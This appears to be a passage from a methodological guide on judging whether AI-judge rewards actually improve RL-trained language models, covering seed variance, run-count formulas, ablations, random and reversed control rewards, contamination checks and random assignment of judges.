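| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS judge, medicine | +0.65 | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS judge, science | +1.50 | +0.65 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| **Average** | +0.73 | +0.94 | +0.31 | −0.79 |
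| **Scores above the reference, of 16** | 10 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

#### Ratings against true/false verdicts

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ratings generally train better policies, because policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. If ratings made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur by chance about 45% of the time (sign test, p ≈ 0.45).

Even that test overstates the evidence, because it treats the 16 scores as independent, and a policy that happens to train well will probably do well on both of its tests. Ratings did better in five of the eight trained comparisons, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven 73% of the time. A paired t-test, which also accounts for the size of each change, gives p ≈ 0.16 and a 95% interval for the average effect of about −0.4 to +1.8 points, so the data are compatible with either a useful benefit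 or none.

The evidence for ratings looks stronger with GPT-OSS-20B alone, where ratings came out ahead on seven of eight scores and in all four trained comparisons. But four out of four has a two-sided p-value of 0.125, and dividing the results by judge, policy and subject gives several chances to find a lopsided result by luck.

The outcome evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same model family as that judge, which is another reason for doubt. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, a policy that learns to write such answers will look better than it is. Both arms of this comparison used GPT-OSS-20B, so some of the bias cancels out. But ratings give the policy more detailed information about the judge's preferences, including any the evaluator shares, so the bias could still favour ratings. Scoring the trained policies again with a grader from another family could test this without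 new training.

The switch to ratings may also have changed the order of the judge's explanation and verdict. The reference prompt tells the judge to write its explanation first, but the published rating prompt lists the score before the explanation. Language models usually fill in fields in the order given, so the rating judge probably gave its score first. If so, the fairer comparison is with the true/false judge that gives its verdict first. Compared with that version, ratings lead to lower results on all eight scores with the Qwen judge, by an average of 1.5 points, and higher results on seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B, by an average of 1.1 points. This would mean that ratings help a stronger judge and harm a weaker one. The experiment was not designed to test that idea, but another run with the fields of the rating prompt reversed would show whether the order matters.

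#### Critique order and batching

Giving the verdict first produced the highest of the three critique scores in 12 of 16 cases, two of them ties. It beat the reference judge in seven of eight trained comparisons (p ≈ 0.07 by the sign test, 0.12 by the t-test). The benefit came almost entirely from the weaker judge, averaging 1.8 points with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and less than 0.1 with GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a wrong critique and then choose a verdict to match it. If that fully explained the benefit, leaving out the critique should have helped about as much, but it gained only 0.8 points on average with the Qwen judge, all from one setting.

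That setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the Qwen judge on science questions, also accounts for about half of the average benefit of both ratings and verdict-first prompts. All the changes are compared with the same reference runs, so if those runs turned out badly by chance in one setting, every alternative would look good there. On RaR-Science the reference policy scored 0.302, below all four alternatives (0.306 to 0.346). Its repeated runs had a standard deviation of only 0.003 on that test, which makes bad luck less likely but doesn't rule it out.

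Batching has the same 10-to-6 split as ratings, in the opposite direction, so the sign test on the scores again gives p ≈ 0.45. But the evidence that batching does harm is stronger, because its losses were much larger than its gains, it lost seven of eight trained comparisons, and the t-test gives p ≈ 0.02. With four changes tested, the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck is about 8%. A team might still accept a loss of 0.8 points to make one call per answer instead of one per rubric item.

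#### Accuracy and ties

Ratings produced the clearest mismatch in these experiments between a judge's static accuracy and its training results. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with ratings but usually trained better policies. Ratings made the Qwen judge more accurate in three of four settings, but the policies it trained with them did better on only three of eight scores. Ratings also appeared more stable when the judge repeated its assessment, but the formula favours them because it counts a change from true to false as complete disagreement and a change from 6 to 7 as only a tenth of that. Batching made the judges less accurate in seven of eight settings and usually made the policies worse, so accuracy and training results mostly agreed. It also made the small judge more lenient, especially towards items near the beginning and middle of the rubric.

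Ties explain some of these results. Ratings reduced the share of tied answer pairs in all eight settings, as expected from a scale with 11 values instead of two. Batching increased ties. With the Qwen judge on science questions, it raised the share of groups in which all eight answers tied from 4.7% to 25.3% for the smaller policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the larger one. Batching also did the most damage in those two settings. But fewer ties can't be the only thing that makes a judge's scores useful, because giving the verdict first increased ties in all four settings with the Qwen judge and all four policies still improved.

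#### Which judge, and which policy

In the same runs, the effect of changing the judge model depended on the prompt. Replacing the Qwen judge with GPT-OSS-20B raised the policies' scores by 1.1 points on average with the reference prompt and by 1.9 points with ratings. With verdict-first prompts, it lowered them by 0.7 points, even though any favouritism by the GPT-OSS evaluator should have helped GPT-OSS-20B.

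Zhang and colleagues repeated the three experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge. Ratings gave higher scores on three of four tests and raised the average by 0.65 points. Verdict-first prompts also gave higher scores on three of four, which Zhang and colleagues count in the prompts' favour, but they lowered the RaR-Medicine score by 3.5 points, so the average fell by 0.5. Batching gave higher scores on two tests but lowered the average by 0.25. These results add little because they are the best-checkpoint scores mentioned earlier, reported without any spread between runs.

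### How many runs each arm needs

A team can estimate before training how many runs it needs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome across seeds, and n the number of runs per arm. The difference between the two arms' averages then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. To detect a true effect Δ reliably, the team needs Δ to be at least $z_\alpha + z_\beta$ times that standard error. Solving for n gives

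$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The usual choices are $z_\alpha = 1.96$, which limits false alarms to 5%, and $z_\beta = 0.84$, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

Verma works this out for a seed standard deviation of 5 points. With these values, $2(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2$ is about 15.7, so detecting an effect of 5 points takes 15.7 × 25/25, or 16 runs per arm after rounding up. Detecting 3 points takes 44 runs per arm, and 2 points takes 99. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed because it treats σ as known, and an exact calculation adds about one run per arm.

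The formula requires the spread between complete training runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the margin of error from a limited number of test questions. Testing a policy on 10,000 questions gives a precise score for that policy, but doesn't show how a policy trained with another seed would have scored. Verma had to retract a claim that training worked equally well with a compressed 4-bit version of a model, because the claim rested on a single seed.

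#### When the seed matters more than the reward

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how misleading single runs can be. Mendi and Bent used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant in a group conversation should speak or stay silent. They compared a reward for correct decisions alone with one that added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. To measure that dependence, they gave the trained model either the first half of its own reasoning or filler text of the same length, and checked how much more often the model kept its original decision when given the real reasoning.

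| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| With bonus for using the reasoning | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

The averages differ by 5.6 percentage points, but runs with the first reward alone differ from one another by up to 18. With one run per reward, the team could have found the bonus ahead by 18 points or behind by almost 5, depending on the seeds. According to the formula, detecting a difference of 5.6 points at this level of noise takes 23 runs per reward.

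A significance test on the test conversations would not have revealed how much results vary between training runs. The first reward produced highly significant results in opposite directions, −7.0 (p = 0.0015) and +11.0 (p < 0.000001). Those tests show that each trained model has the property, but not whether the reward would produce it again, so Mendi and Bent treat the training run as the unit of analysis. Their rewards followed fixed rules and they did not measure task performance, so the amount of noise may be different in experiments with AI judges.

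Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found similar noise in ordinary accuracy. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning in Greek three times, with the same data and settings. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had been trying to interpret, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

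Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. For a 90% chance of detecting the largest reported effect, 6.3 points, the formula gives 11 runs per arm. It gives 3 at the low end of the interval and about 400 at the high end. The three scores also look less like draws from a bell curve than like the result of an occasional failed run. If a third of all runs score 7 or 8 points low, two single runs of the same recipe will differ by that much 44% of the time.

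#### When the seed hardly matters

Li Chen and colleagues found much less noise. They repeated their best GRPO run with three seeds from the same checkpoint. The scores differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out data from their own training set and by 0.6 and 0.4 points on two other benchmarks. Their reward was a fixed formula based on where the model clicked. Testing added no noise, since three repeat tests of one checkpoint on different machines gave the same number of correct clicks.

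A range of 0.9 points across three runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Zhang and colleagues' reference runs have a typical standard deviation of about 0.8 points across the 16 scores. The number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect therefore varies widely.

| Source of the estimate | Training signal | Seed standard deviation | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
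| Verma | Rewards checked by a program | 5 points | 99 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Worked examples, no reinforcement learning | 4.4 points | 76 |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI judges | about 0.8 points | 3 |
| Li Chen and colleagues | Reward from a fixed formula | about 0.5 points | 2 |

A team should measure the noise in both arms of its own experiment rather than use a standard deviation from someone else's, because a tenfold difference in standard deviation changes the number of runs needed a hundredfold. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, the standard deviation was 9.1 points with one reward and 2.4 with the other. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the smallest policy's ResearchQA score had a standard deviation of 2.1 points when the Qwen judge gave true/false verdicts and 7.1 when it gave ratings. If the arms differ like this, $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$ replaces $2\sigma^2$ in the formula.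 Li Chen and colleagues measured the spread for only one of their methods, so they had to assume the others were equally stable.

Reducing the noise can take less compute than adding runs. Pairing runs that share a seed or using a more stable training setup may help. Verma found that the standard deviation across seeds was about a third as large with the 4-bit model as with the 16-bit version, which cut the number of runs needed to support the same claim from 56 to about 7.

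More seeds would only partly settle the question about ratings, because the effect seems to vary with the judge, the policy and the subject. Across Zhang and colleagues' eight trained comparisons, the effect averaged 0.73 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If those figures are right, an experiment would need about 25 such comparisons, covering new judges, policies or subjects, to have an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit.

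## Ablations and control rewards

A policy can improve during training even if the judge has no medical knowledge. It may learn to put its answers where the grading program looks for them. It may rely more often on a method it already used most of the time. If its pretraining data contained the test questions, it may get better at reciting the answers. The medical team therefore can't credit its judge just because the trained policy beats the original one.

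To find out what the judge contributed, the team can remove its score from the reward (an ablation) or replace it with a score that lacks some of the judge's information (a control reward).

### What each control keeps and removes

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No judge term | Other rewards, such as one for correct answers | Everything the judge adds, including its ability to break ties |
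| Constant score | Other rewards | The same as removing the judge term |
| Random score | Training with updates of a normal size | The link between answers and scores, and the judge's own pattern of ties and gaps |
| Judge's scores shuffled within a group | The judge's exact set of scores for each question | Which answer earned which score |
| Reversed score | The size of every advantage | The judge's direction, which it turns around |
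| Length-only score | The judge's preference for long or short answers | Everything else the judge responds to |

In GRPO, a constant score is useless as a separate control because adding the same amount to every score in a group does not change the advantages. Replacing the judge with a constant is therefore the same as removing the judge term. If the judge supplied the only reward, every advantage is then zero and the policy does not change, since the drift penalty only pulls it towards its starting point.

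Removing the judge term from the reward can also change how many questions the policy learns from. Suppose the reward combines correctness with the judge's score, and the policy samples eight answers to each question. When all eight are correct, only the judge's score can differ between them, so without it the policy learns nothing from that question. A difference between training with and without the judge term could therefore come from the judge's knowledge or just from the extra updates.

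Random scores keep the updates but make them aimless. Since a random score has no connection with the answer, the expected push on the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)] = 0$$

at least for a first step that GRPO doesn't clip. But random scores can produce more updates than the judge did. If a coin flip decides each score, all eight answers tie in only 0.8% of groups, far below the 38.8% that Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-20B's bare verdicts.

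Shuffling the judge's own scores within each group avoids that problem. In the earlier example with eight scored answers, the group would still have the same set of advantages, but the worst answer's penalty of −2.56 would go to a random answer. The shuffle has to stay within the group because shuffling across questions would also change which questions have tied scores and which have widely spread ones.

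Reversing the scores flips the sign of every advantage, so the worst answer in the same example would get +2.56. This tests whether the policy responds to the signal at all. For a length-only score, the team replaces each score with the average score that the judge gives to answers of that length. If the policy improves just as much, the judge's scores were no more useful for training than answer length alone.

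For judges that only mark answers right or wrong, there is a simple prediction of how these controls should behave. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, the learning signal is proportional to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

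if the errors are otherwise random. A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 0.7. Coin flips have a J of 0, and reversing the judge gives −0.7. In theory the policy learns when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative.

Some experiments fit this well. In one by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark even though the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% when they flipped none. When they flipped half, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

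### Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

The best-known experiment with random rewards had a very different result. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. A program, not an AI judge, normally rewards answers to such problems by comparing the final answer with the correct one. The paper replaced these rewards with several others, including random ones.

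| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Correct format, whatever the answer | 13.8 points |

The model trained with rewards for correct answers scored 29.1 points higher than the untrained model and 7.7 points higher than the model trained with random rewards, a difference of about 38 of the 500 problems. Both comparisons are valid, but the second matters more to a team deciding whether to pay for a good reward. If the researchers had trained only the arm with correct rewards, they might have credited the reward with the full 29.1 points, nearly four times its advantage over random rewards.

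Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points and spurious rewards by 21.4, but correct answers may have contributed much more than the 7.7-point difference to the policy that learned from them, because the two policies seem to have improved in different ways. Before training, the model worked through 65% of the problems by writing code that it never ran. This "code reasoning" rose to over 90% with spurious rewards, while *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Shao and colleagues saw it become less common with correct rewards.

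The effect also depends on the model. Shao and colleagues found that rewards that improved Qwen often didn't improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2. A team therefore can't subtract 21.4 points from its own result or assume that random rewards would do nothing. It has to run the control on its own policy. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines as a diagnostic.

### Why random rewards can help

Researchers have offered four main explanations: clipping, contamination, the strength of the starting model, and abilities that the model has but rarely uses.

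#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the limit that GRPO puts on each update. Suppose an update gains nothing from raising a token's probability by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 can then rise only to 0.024, while one at 0.6 can rise to 0.72, and one at 0.85 never reaches the limit because probabilities stop at 1. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down, but the limit cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so common habits could become more common. One of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's common habits is code reasoning, which tends to go with correct answers.

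Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive bounds on this bias and conclude that it is too weak to provide a meaningful learning signal. They find that clipping makes the policy's answers less varied, but that this alone doesn't improve them. They also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families. Reasoning in code can't fully explain the gains from spurious rewards either, because *Mirage or Method?* found two kinds of task on which such rewards helped a Llama model that almost never reasons in code.

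#### Contamination and format

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen MATH-500 in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen's training, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500. The medical team could run the same test on its own benchmark by cutting the questions short.

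The evidence that memory caused the gains is weaker. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. One of the easier examples has the answer 8586.00036544592, and writing code without running it is unlikely to help a model find that. The failure of random rewards on this test is therefore also consistent with the clipping explanation.

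*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that spurious rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

Part of the gain may come from the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. Training largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it already had without the template, so a better prompt would have achieved much the same without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies reported in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results, and they argue that a trained model should at least beat the original with good prompting. The medical team could run this control before any training, and it takes little compute.

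A reward's gains don't always come from better formatting. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training with each of four rewards raised a model's MATH-500 score from 71.6 to between 77.6 and 81.0. Only 1.8% of the original model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, so better formatting can explain at most 1.8 points of a gain of at least 6. The four rewards worked almost equally well, even though one came from a reward model that wasn't given reference answers. On AlpacaEval 2, an open-ended benchmark, the same trained models scored between 29.9 and 61.2, so comparing the rewards only on MATH-500 would have missed most of the difference between them.

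#### Strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a random reward has fewer chances to reinforce a wrong answer when the model answers most training questions correctly. Strong models should therefore suffer less damage and be more likely to improve. Whether random rewards reliably improve models is disputed. Chen and colleagues also describe work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes made reasoning worse.

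Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the accuracy explanation with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and a later one trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. They had each checkpoint write a set of answers, assigned the answers random rewards and trained both checkpoints on both sets. Within each set, both checkpoints saw the same answers with the same rewards, so neither could have been luckier in which answers earned a reward. They ran each combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

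| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy | Average gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% | +0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% | +0.4 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% | +2.3 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% | +11.7 |

The last column follows from the others. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, one run gained 66.5 points and accounted for almost all of the later checkpoint's average gain. Without the best run in each group, the two checkpoints differ by only 0.2 points. The result is much more robust with the later checkpoint's answers, since a difference of about 9 points remains. But there the later checkpoint was learning from its own answers and the earlier one from another model's, which may account for part of the gap.

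#### Abilities the model rarely uses

Mao and colleagues conclude that the later checkpoint had abilities it did not yet use reliably, and that even random updates could bring them out. The identical answers show that the quality of the training answers can't be the only factor, but the later checkpoint was also more accurate from the start, so they don't show that hidden ability was the other factor. In a separate comparison, two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so current accuracy is a poor guide to what training can achieve.

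Mao and colleagues also trained a checkpoint on prompts without any mathematics problem. When they replaced only the question with random tokens and kept the instruction to solve it, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% with random rewards. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The gains can't have come from memorizing answers to the training problems, because the prompts contained none. They may have come from practice with the format, since the instruction asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final line in a fixed form.

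Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different models. The team can use a random-reward arm without choosing between the explanations, but contamination would need a separate remedy. If both arms produce the same memorized answers, a benchmark can hide a real difference between them, and only new test questions would reveal it.

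### Reversing a reward in Connect Four

*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used a reversed reward to test a training signal for the board game Connect Four. All agents received a reward for winning. One arm also received a reward for each move, which a program calculated from simple rules, such as a bonus for creating a threat. Another arm received the same per-move reward with its sign reversed. Each arm had three seeds and played 60 games per seed.

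| Reward | Wins by seed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Winning only | 38, 27, 38 | 57.2% |
| Winning plus move reward | 30, 27, 27 | 46.7% |
| Winning plus reversed move reward | 1, 1, 3 | 2.8% |

The arm without the move reward did better than the arm with it. Comparing only the last two arms would have hidden this, because the move reward led by 44 points there. Luan and colleagues conclude that a reward can strongly influence learning without being useful, and the data support this. The reversed reward ruined performance with every seed, as one would expect from a signal that penalizes winning moves and rewards missing them.

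The data are less clear about whether the original move reward did harm. The arm with the reward finished 8 and 11 games behind the arm without it on two seeds and tied on the third (paired t-test, p ≈ 0.19). The experiment gives no evidence that the move reward helped, but three seeds are too few to show that it hurt.

This reward came from rules, but Luan and colleagues also tested one from a language model. The model scored many positions and moves in advance, and the agent received the stored score whenever an exact match came up. When they later tested the checkpoints from all ten seeds under the same conditions, the agents trained with these scores won 133 of 200 games, as did those trained without them.

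Missing scores may help explain that tie. In the first three runs, only 34% of lookups found a stored score, so the agent got no score on about two-thirds of its moves. About 80% of the stored scores pointed in the right direction. The ablation shows that this system gained nothing measurable from its judge, but the same judge might have done better if it had scored every move. A team that finds no effect should check its training logs for missing scores before it discards the judge.

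### A judge for a strategy game

Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, trained Qwen3-8B to play Freeciv, a game in which players build civilizations over many turns. The current score can be misleading because a player who invests in growth may trail for a long time and still finish ahead. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to predict which of two positions would end with the higher score. On pairs where the position with the lower current score finished higher, the judge was right 77.5% of the time.

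The experiments compared rewards based on the judge, on the final score, and on the current score. Training moved backwards through the game in four phases, starting with the last 20 turns and ending with full games of 120 turns. Each result is an average over three seeds.

| Reward | Gain in phase with 80 turns left | Gain in full-game phase | Final score in full games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
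| Current score | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
| Judge | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
| Current score early, judge later | – | 5.21 | 22.37 |
| Final score early, judge later | – | 5.15 | 23.35 |

With 80 turns left, the judge's gain was 77% larger than the next best reward's, and the judge was ahead on all three seeds. Its lead over the final-score reward ranged from 0.7 to 6.9 points (paired t-test, p ≈ 0.16).

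The unequal starting points are a bigger problem than the small number of seeds. Each phase began with the policy that the same reward had produced in the previous phase, so the arms had different weights by this point. In the previous phase, the judge reward had produced a gain of 3.61 points, compared with 7.11 for the final-score reward. A policy that has fallen behind can gain more simply by catching up.

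One run suggests that this happened. At the end of the phase with 80 turns left, the judge's policy for seed 45 scored 52.4, the lowest among policies trained with a single reward, whose scores ranged up to 60.2. If Liu and colleagues list the gains in order of seed, this run also had the judge's largest gain, 11.6 points, and so must have started the phase at about 40.8, almost exactly the untrained model's score of 40.7. Separating the judge's effect from catching up would require starting all three arms from the same checkpoint.

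Over full games, the judge alone finished about 2 points behind both other rewards. Switching to the judge partway through produced the highest average score, but only by 0.06 points over the current-score reward. The fairest comparison is between the mixed rewards and the judge alone, because those arms started from the same checkpoint. The mixed rewards gained 2.4 points more on average, which shows that a reward other than the judge worked better early in the game, but not how much the judge added later.

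In one of two other ablations Liu and colleagues ran, the judge scored only the last position of each game instead of guiding every decision. With 40 turns left, the policy's training score fell by 0.13 points per training round, compared with a rise of 0.44 when the judge guided every decision. This suggests that the timing of feedback matters, although there were only two seeds.

In the other ablation, they kept the judge's design and training pairs but took the labels from GPT-5.6-sol's preferences instead of the outcomes of replayed games. The judge's accuracy on misleading pairs fell from 61.0% to 39.1%. They measured only accuracy. To show that labels from real outcomes lead to better play, they would also have to train a policy with the judge that learned from preferences.

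### A judge that checks reasoning about photos

Face recognition systems have to distinguish a live person from a printed photo, a video on a screen or a mask. Yu and Yu (2026), in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to describe the evidence in a photo and give a verdict on whether it shows a live person. They rewarded the model for the correct format, a correct verdict and a high score from a 32-billion-parameter judge, which assessed whether the reasoning matched the image. They call the judge the "active ingredient" of their method.

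The table shows error rates on two benchmarks with photos unlike those in training. Lower is better.

| Training | LCC-FASD | MSU-MFSD |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.288 | 0.431 |
| Without the judge, one run | 0.270 | 0.429 |
| Judge weight 0.3, one run | 0.281 | 0.417 |
| Judge weight 0.4, three seeds | 0.273, 0.277, 0.282 | 0.409, 0.404, 0.427 |
| Judge weight 0.5, one run | 0.280 | 0.435 |

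On LCC-FASD, the run without the judge had a lower error rate than every run with it, so the format and verdict rewards alone can explain the whole improvement. The case for the judge depends on MSU-MFSD, where the model hardly improved without the judge. Yu and Yu argue that this benchmark is harder and that only the judge kept the model from relying on shortcuts.

That explanation is plausible, but one run without the judge can't establish it. The three seeds with the judge average 0.413 on MSU-MFSD, against 0.429 for the run without it, and the worst of the three is only 0.002 better than that run. If results without the judge vary as much as those with it, the difference has a p-value of about 0.38. Raising the judge's weight to 0.5 made the result worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

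The arms may also have differed in learning rate. Yu and Yu write that the run without the judge shared every other component with the full method, but they also describe the weight of 0.4 as using "a lower learning rate" than the other weights. At twice the learning rate, the full method had an error rate of 0.423 on MSU-MFSD, which reduces its lead to 0.006. Yu and Yu also claim that no choice of learning rate or drift penalty achieved the gain without the judge, but all the runs in that comparison used the judge, so the comparison cannot support the claim.

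Yu and Yu also tell the judge whether the face is real and ask whether the reasoning supports that answer, so its score partly repeats the reward for a correct verdict. Even if more seeds confirmed the gain on MSU-MFSD, it could come from the judge checking the evidence in the image, from the repeated label, or from breaking ties among eight answers with the same verdict. Shuffling the judge's scores among answers with the same verdict would still break ties and preserve the scores' link to the label, but the scores would no longer reflect each answer's reasoning. If the gain survived, it could not come from the judge's assessment of the reasoning.

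### Training on shuffled targets

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, ran a similar test with a signal that came from a program rather than an AI judge. Agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, and at each step predicted what they would see next. The program checked each prediction. Wang kept this signal the same and changed how it entered training, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the signal's content from that of its delivery.

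As an extra reward in ordinary GRPO, the prediction signal was disastrous. On ALFWorld, the agents' predictions became almost perfect while their success on the actual tasks fell to about zero. Reducing the weight of the reward didn't help, and the formula for the advantage explains why. If every attempt in a group fails at the task, the rewards differ only through the prediction term. With weight λ and prediction score $s_i$, the advantage is

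$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar s}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

and λ cancels. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the agents collapsed each time. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation brought them back level with agents that had no prediction reward.

The same algebra applies to a judge. If all answers to a question tie on the other rewards, a judge with a weight of 0.3 has the same influence as one with a weight of 0.5. A team therefore can't assume that a smaller weight reduces the judge's influence. This also makes the different weights in the face study harder to interpret.

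Wang then used the predictions as an extra training loss that taught the model to write the true next observation. In the placebo arms, the model learned to write shuffled observations, random words or random tokens instead. Another control used the same amount of computing without a target.

| Target of the extra loss (4-billion-parameter model) | Success, seed 0 | Success, seed 42 |
|---|---|---|
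| True next observation | 68.6% | 57.9% |
| Placebo | 78.8% (average of several) | 67.9% (one run) |

Agents trained to predict the world scored 9 to 20 points higher than the control without a target, which reached 48.6%, but agents whose targets contained no information did even better. Wang concludes that the extra training updates helped by acting as a regularizer, a general constraint on learning, and that the content of the predictions contributed nothing measurable. Two seeds are too few to show that placebo targets are better than true ones, but they are enough to cast serious doubt on the idea that the predictions caused the gain.

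Shuffled judge scores might not have the same benefit. An extra loss always pulls the model towards some text, whereas shuffled scores in GRPO raise and lower the probability of answers equally on average. The content of the targets also mattered more in the larger, 8-billion-parameter model. With true targets at full weight, two of three runs collapsed and the third gave the best result of any run with true targets. None of the placebo runs collapsed.

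## Assigning judges at random and pairing runs

The medical team can give both arms the same learning rate, prompts and number of updates, but it can't list everything that might affect a training run. Suppose it trains four policies with its old judge in March and four with a new judge in April, and an engineer changes the software that samples the answers in between. If the April policies turn out better, the team can't tell whether the new judge or the software change was responsible. If the team had assigned judges to the eight runs at random, both arms would probably have included runs from both months.

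Assigning judges at random also protects the comparison against causes that nobody has thought of. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Ronald Fisher, who wanted to know how pesticides affect crop yields. But random assignment doesn't remove differences that the judge itself causes. If the new judge often fails to return a score, its runs will have more missing rewards, and the measured effect will include the effect of those missing rewards.

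Random assignment also allows a test that doesn't depend on how the noise is distributed. If the choice of judge made no difference, the eight outcomes would have been the same under any assignment. The team can divide the eight results into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways and count how many give a difference at least as large as the real one. If only the real division and the same division with the judges swapped do, the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three runs per arm, there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10, however large the effect.

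### Runs, prompts or users

Testing a claim about training requires comparing whole runs, because each run produces one policy. Published experiments compare whole runs, but none seems to have assigned judges to them at random. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained separate policies with each version of their judges. *MICA* (2026), a study of chatbots for emotional support, trained four base models with each of three judges, using the same recipe for all 12 runs. The lack of random assignment matters less here than in medicine because copies of the same weights, unlike patients, don't differ before treatment.

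Having only one run per combination is a bigger weakness. The *MICA* design allows four comparisons between any two judges, one per base model, and if the judges were equally good, one of them would still win all four by chance one time in eight. The published reward curves can't be used to tell which judge is better either, since each judge scores on its own scale.

Assigning judges to prompts within a single run looks much cheaper, because one run may contain 10,000 prompts. But all these prompts update the same weights. If $z_j$ is the judge that scores prompt j, and $e_{ij}$ is the effect of the update from prompt j on the outcome for prompt i, then for small updates

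$$Y_i \approx Y_i^0 + \sum_{j=1}^{N} e_{ij}(z_j)$$

where $Y_i^0$ is the outcome before training. The outcome for each prompt depends on the judges of all N prompts, and its own judge affects only one term of the sum.

Suppose every update with judge A improves the policy by 0.001 points on all prompts, and every update with judge B improves it by 0.0005 points. After 10,000 prompts, a policy trained with A alone has gained 10 points and one trained with B alone has gained 5. If the team gives each judge a random half of the prompts, the policy gains 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 points on all of them. Comparing the prompts A scored with those B scored would then show no difference between the judges, even though training with A alone gains 5 points more than training with B alone.

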